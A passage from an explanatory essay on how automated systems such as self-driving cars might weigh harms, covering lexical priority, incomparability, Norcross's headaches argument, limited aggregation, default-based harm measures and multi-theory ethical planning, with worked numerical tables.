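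They also compare the challenges to cognitive therapy. That is a risky model for research, because an analyst who challenges only people who refuse to trade, and stops as soon as they name a number, will find trade-offs whatever those people believed at the start.

### What lexical priority requires

Some people keep their refusal after every challenge and apply it to outcomes as well as acts. Suppose a car can stay in its lane and kill some dogs, or swerve and add one in a billion to the driver's risk of death. With a dog's weight at 0.02, the two methods compare like this:

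| Dogs in the lane | Harm from staying | Harm from swerving | Weighted sum | Lexical priority for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.000000001 | Swerve | Stay |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.000000001 | Swerve | Stay |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.000000001 | Swerve | Stay |

A weighted sum would agree with the last column only if the dog's weight were less than 0.000000001 divided by the number of dogs, so no positive weight works for every number of dogs. A weight of zero doesn't work either, because under lexical priority, killing fewer dogs is still better when the people are equally safe.

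In practice, a programmer could get the same behaviour from a weighted sum. If a car never meets more than 1,000 dogs and measures risk to the nearest billionth, a weight of one ten-trillionth for each dog is small enough.

A common fix is to give people priority only when the risk to them is above a threshold, such as one in a million. But suppose a fleet makes ten million trips a year and each adds 0.9 in a million to someone's risk of death. The fleet will kill about nine people a year, yet no single trip is risky enough for the priority to apply. If the regulator applies the threshold to the yearly total instead, the priority applies almost everywhere again. And below the threshold, the car still needs a trade-off rate.

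### Outcomes that may be incomparable

Suppose someone compares one driver's death with the deaths of 200 dogs and, after careful thought, finds neither outcome worse. If the two were equally bad, the deaths of 201 dogs would be worse than the driver's death, because they are worse than the deaths of 200. But few people who hesitated at 200 would be certain at 201. So the outcomes were not equally bad, and if neither was worse, they are incomparable. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument because the usual version adds a small improvement to one of two options.

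The weak point is the step from "the person finds neither worse" to "neither is worse". If one driver's death were in fact as bad as the deaths of 350 dogs, it would be worse than the deaths of either number of dogs, and the person wouldn't know it. Defenders of incomparability reply that the person may know everything about the driver and the dogs, so it is hard to see what fact could be missing.

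The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts the argument and concludes that no comparison holds between such options. Ruth Chang thinks they can still be compared by a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her main argument starts with one dog's death, which is clearly less bad than a driver's and therefore comparable with it. Adding one more dog surely can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so after 199 additions, 200 dogs' deaths are still comparable with the driver's. Since neither outcome is worse and they aren't equally bad, they must be related in some other way.

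Luke Elson objects that this argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet adding enough grains does. If the small-step principle fails for heaps, it may fail for harms too.

John Broome's explanation also relies on vagueness. On his view, "worse than a driver's death", like "heap", has no sharp boundary, so for some numbers of dogs it is indeterminate which outcome is worse. He argues that incomparability can't also explain these cases. If there were a zone of numbers for which neither outcome was worse, its upper edge would presumably be vague. At some number, it would then be false that the driver's death is worse, but not false that the dogs' deaths are. Broome holds that if it is false that one outcome is worse and not false that the other is, then the other is worse. The dogs' deaths would therefore be worse at that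 number, which would make the edge sharp. He finds that implausible, so he rejects the zone. Critics reject his principle because a claim that isn't false need not be true.

| View | One driver against 200 dogs | Consequence for a single score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is worse or they are equal, but nobody knows which | A correct score exists, and analysts can try to estimate it |
| Incomparability (Raz) | No comparison holds | No single score is correct |
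| Parity (Chang) | They are on a par | No single score is correct, although the outcomes are comparable |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate which is worse | Several sets of weights are acceptable, and none is uniquely right |

On Raz's and Chang's views, two outcomes can be unequal without either being better. A single score cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

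Without a single score, a regulator can make things worse through a series of permissible choices. Suppose it may choose either of two incomparable options. It replaces a car design that kills 200 dogs a year with one that kills one driver, and later replaces that with one that kills 201 dogs. Together, the two changes kill one more dog every year with no benefit. The regulator can avoid this only by keeping track of its earlier choices.

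### Many headaches against one death

The dispute is sharper when the lesser harm is trivial. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compared a death with headaches, in an argument that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, summarise. Most people seem to accept all of these claims:

1. One premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches, or any other number of them.
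2. Five million headaches are worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. People with headaches drive to the shop for painkillers, and in the example the drive carries that risk.
3. Five million people each running that risk is worse than one death. If a poisonous gas exposed a city to it, about five people would die.

The claims form a circle, so they can't all be true if "worse than" is transitive. Norcross rejects the first one. If a death counts as 1, someone who drives to buy a painkiller treats a headache as counting for at least 0.000001, so a little over a million headaches outweigh a death.

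One objection is that the driver takes a risk for their own benefit, whereas a person left to die to spare others their headaches is harmed for other people's benefit. This is an objection to an act, but Norcross's argument is about how bad the outcomes are.

Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise known as limited aggregation. Harms to different people add up, but a harm counts against a competing one only if it is serious enough by comparison. Enough lost legs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. To decide which harms are serious enough, Voorhoeve starts from when people may put themselves first. Someone may save their own leg instead of a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

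This matches many people's judgements about simple cases, but it produces circular rankings. Suppose a death scores 1, a lost leg 0.1 and a broken finger 0.01, and a harm counts only if it is at least a twentieth as bad as the worst one competing with it.

| Choice | Totals that count | What to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 11 lost legs | 1 against 1.1 | The lost legs |
| 11 lost legs or 111 broken fingers | 1.1 against 1.11 | The broken fingers |
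| 1 death or 111 broken fingers | 1 against 0 | The death |

If all three options are available, the death makes the fingers too trivial to count, so the rescuer should save the legs. If the person in danger of dying turns out to be safe, the rescuer should switch from the legs to the fingers, even though neither of those harms has changed. Defenders can accept this by arguing that the worst harm at stake affects which other harms are relevant.

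Risk is harder to handle. In the case of the poisonous gas, each resident's expected harm is 0.000001, far too little to count against a certain death. Yet about five residents will die. If the theory is applied to each person's prospects, it implies saving the one and letting the five die. If it is applied to who will eventually die, some very small risks have to count as deaths, including the risk of driving to buy painkillers.

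In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2025) defends simply adding up harms. He imagines Amy, who has a separate desire for each person to flourish, so the more people suffer, the more it troubles her. He also imagines Jim, who wants only the worst-off person to do better and stops caring about anyone's suffering once he finds somebody worse off. Chappell thinks Amy is clearly the better person, and that taking each person seriously means adding up harms.

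On Voorhoeve's view, unlike Jim's, numbers count when the harms are similar. But Chappell also argues that nobody's suffering should count for less because of what is happening to someone else, and under limited aggregation a headache stops counting when a stranger is dying. A defender can answer that the headache still matters but gives the person who has it no claim to help in that situation. The defender then keeps limited aggregation as a rule for rescuers but gives up using it to score outcomes.

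### Measuring harm against a default

Beckers and colleagues try to avoid Norcross's circle by changing how to measure harm. In their approach, an act harms someone only if it causes them to end up below a default level of welfare. The amount is

h = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the person's actual welfare, u′ is what it would have been under an alternative and d is the default. If a customer has only $5 and the normal tip is $20, leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, because $5 was the most the waiter could have received.

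The choice of default can decide the result. For example, medication might keep a patient's welfare at 0.5. Surgery would raise it to 1 but has a 1% chance of killing the patient, which counts as a welfare of 0.

| Default | Harm from medication | Expected harm from surgery | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 0.5 | 0.01 | Surgery |
| Present condition (0.5) | 0 | 0.005 | Medication |

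Beckers and colleagues regard the second default as reasonable for a patient who has got used to the medication. But with that default, the method ranks medication above surgery however safe the surgery is, because even a one-in-a-billion risk counts as some harm and missing a cure counts as none. The method therefore has the same fault as lexical priority.

They also replace each probability p with a weighted one, w(p), to allow for how people react to risk. They argue that Norcross's circle depends on treating two different risks as the same. People are used to driving and treat its risk as almost zero, but they exaggerate the risk of a gas leak because it is new and frightening. The five million risks therefore count for less than the headaches in the second claim and for more than a death in the third.

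That may well explain why people accept all three claims, but it doesn't justify them. In another of the researchers' examples, the risk of a fatal crash is one in a million per trip at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. If people treat both risks as zero, the faster car seems better because it saves time. But over ten million trips it kills about five more people, and the weighted score doesn't count those deaths. Exaggerating risks can also cause deaths. Beckers and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which significantly increased deaths.

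For cases with one victim, they suggest adding a penalty, α, to the total when the average harm to some identifiable group, which can be a single person, is much greater than the average for everyone. Suppose a death counts for 1, a headache counts for 0.000002, and α is 20. One death then scores 21, and five million headaches score 10. But eleven million headaches score 22, so the penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death. If α is larger than the total score of any possible number of headaches, one death always counts as worse, and the penalty has become a lexical priority.

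### Alternatives to a single score

Analysts who doubt that one set of weights is right can use methods that assume less about the weights. In the car example, braking (A) gives the child a 0.10 chance of dying, the ditch (B) gives the driver a 0.06 chance, and the verge (C) gives the child a 0.02 chance, the driver 0.01 and the dog 0.90.

A rule could first forbid any option that gives a person more than a 0.05 chance of death, then apply the weighted sum to the remaining options. Only the verge passes at that limit. With a limit of 0.08, the ditch passes too, and the car has to weigh the two as before. With a limit of 0.01, nothing passes and the rule doesn't select an option. Somebody still has to choose the limit and decide what the car should do when every option exceeds it.

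A limit can be a rule about policies instead of a probability. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum describes a Kantian view on which moral rules apply to maxims, which are general policies linking circumstances, means and ends. Such a rule might forbid the policy of steering towards bystanders to protect the driver. It would then forbid steering onto the verge, however small the risk to the child, unless the policy's wording made an exception.

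**Discarding only options that are worse on every property** needs no weights, but it discards none of the three options, so it resolves none of the moral disagreement. Braking is best for the driver, the ditch is best for the child, and the verge is safer for the child than braking and safer for the driver than the ditch. The method would reject only something like braking late, which raises the child's risk and helps nobody.

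**Ranges of weights.** An analyst can keep every set of weights that seems reasonable and discard the options that lose under all of them. As before, this rules out braking for any child's weight above 0.6 and leaves the ditch and the verge. The table gives the verge's total, which must be below 0.060 to beat the ditch.

| Dogs per driver | Child's weight 1 | Child's weight 1.5 | Child's weight 2 |
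|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| 25 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.086 |

If the child's weight is between 1 and 2, the verge scores better whenever a driver counts for more than 90 dogs, and the ditch scores better whenever a driver counts for fewer than 30. People who agree that the driver's weight falls in one of these ranges don't need to settle anything else.

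Between 30 and 90, the method doesn't rank either option above the other. One tiebreaker is to compare how much worse each option could be than the other and pick the one with the smaller maximum. Over the weights in the table, the ditch is at most 0.021 worse than the verge, while the verge can be up to 0.026 worse than the ditch, so the tiebreaker favors the ditch. If the range stopped at 35 dogs per driver instead of 25, it would favor the verge. The decision then depends on the most extreme weights the analyst included, which are usually the ones they considered least.

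The next step depends on why there is a range. If the analyst doesn't know the right weights, more research may narrow it. If Broome is right that the comparison is vague, research won't narrow it. If the range covers different people's views, an analyst who narrows it favors some of those views over others.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that a single scale can make ten injuries equal to one death, which they think doesn't match intuition. Their planner evaluates a sequence of actions separately under each moral theory, using that theory's own measure, such as expected deaths or broken duties. It also ranks the theories and allows ties.

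Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house. His next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes the insulin at once, there is a 0.15 chance that he alone dies, a 0.15 chance that Carla alone dies and a 0.10 chance that both do.

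| Plan | Expected deaths | Chance of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the delivery | 0.84 | 0 |
| Wait an hour, then steal if still alive | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Steal now | 0.50 | 1 |

No plan is worse than another at both avoiding theft and saving lives. Hal should wait if the duty not to steal ranks first, and steal now if saving lives ranks first.

For theories with equal rank, the planner evaluates each possible outcome in hindsight. A decision is open to regret if the result violates a theory and another action would have made that violation less likely. For example, suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. Making the beauty product is regrettable because the company gave up the chance to save lives, while researching the drug isn't, even if it fails, because the company took a reasonable risk. The planner picks the action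 with the lowest probability of regret. This avoids weights but ignores how much there is to regret, so the planner could choose a 10% chance of regretting a death over a 20% chance of regretting a bruise.

On the bend, one theory might require minimising expected human deaths and another might forbid endangering the child. Braking is worse than the ditch or the verge under either theory, so it can be ruled out. The verge has the fewest expected deaths, 0.03 against the ditch's 0.06, but only the ditch keeps the child out of danger. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the owners, regulators and affected people who have to approve the system. Those people would have to rank the two theories before the car could choose between the ditch and the verge.
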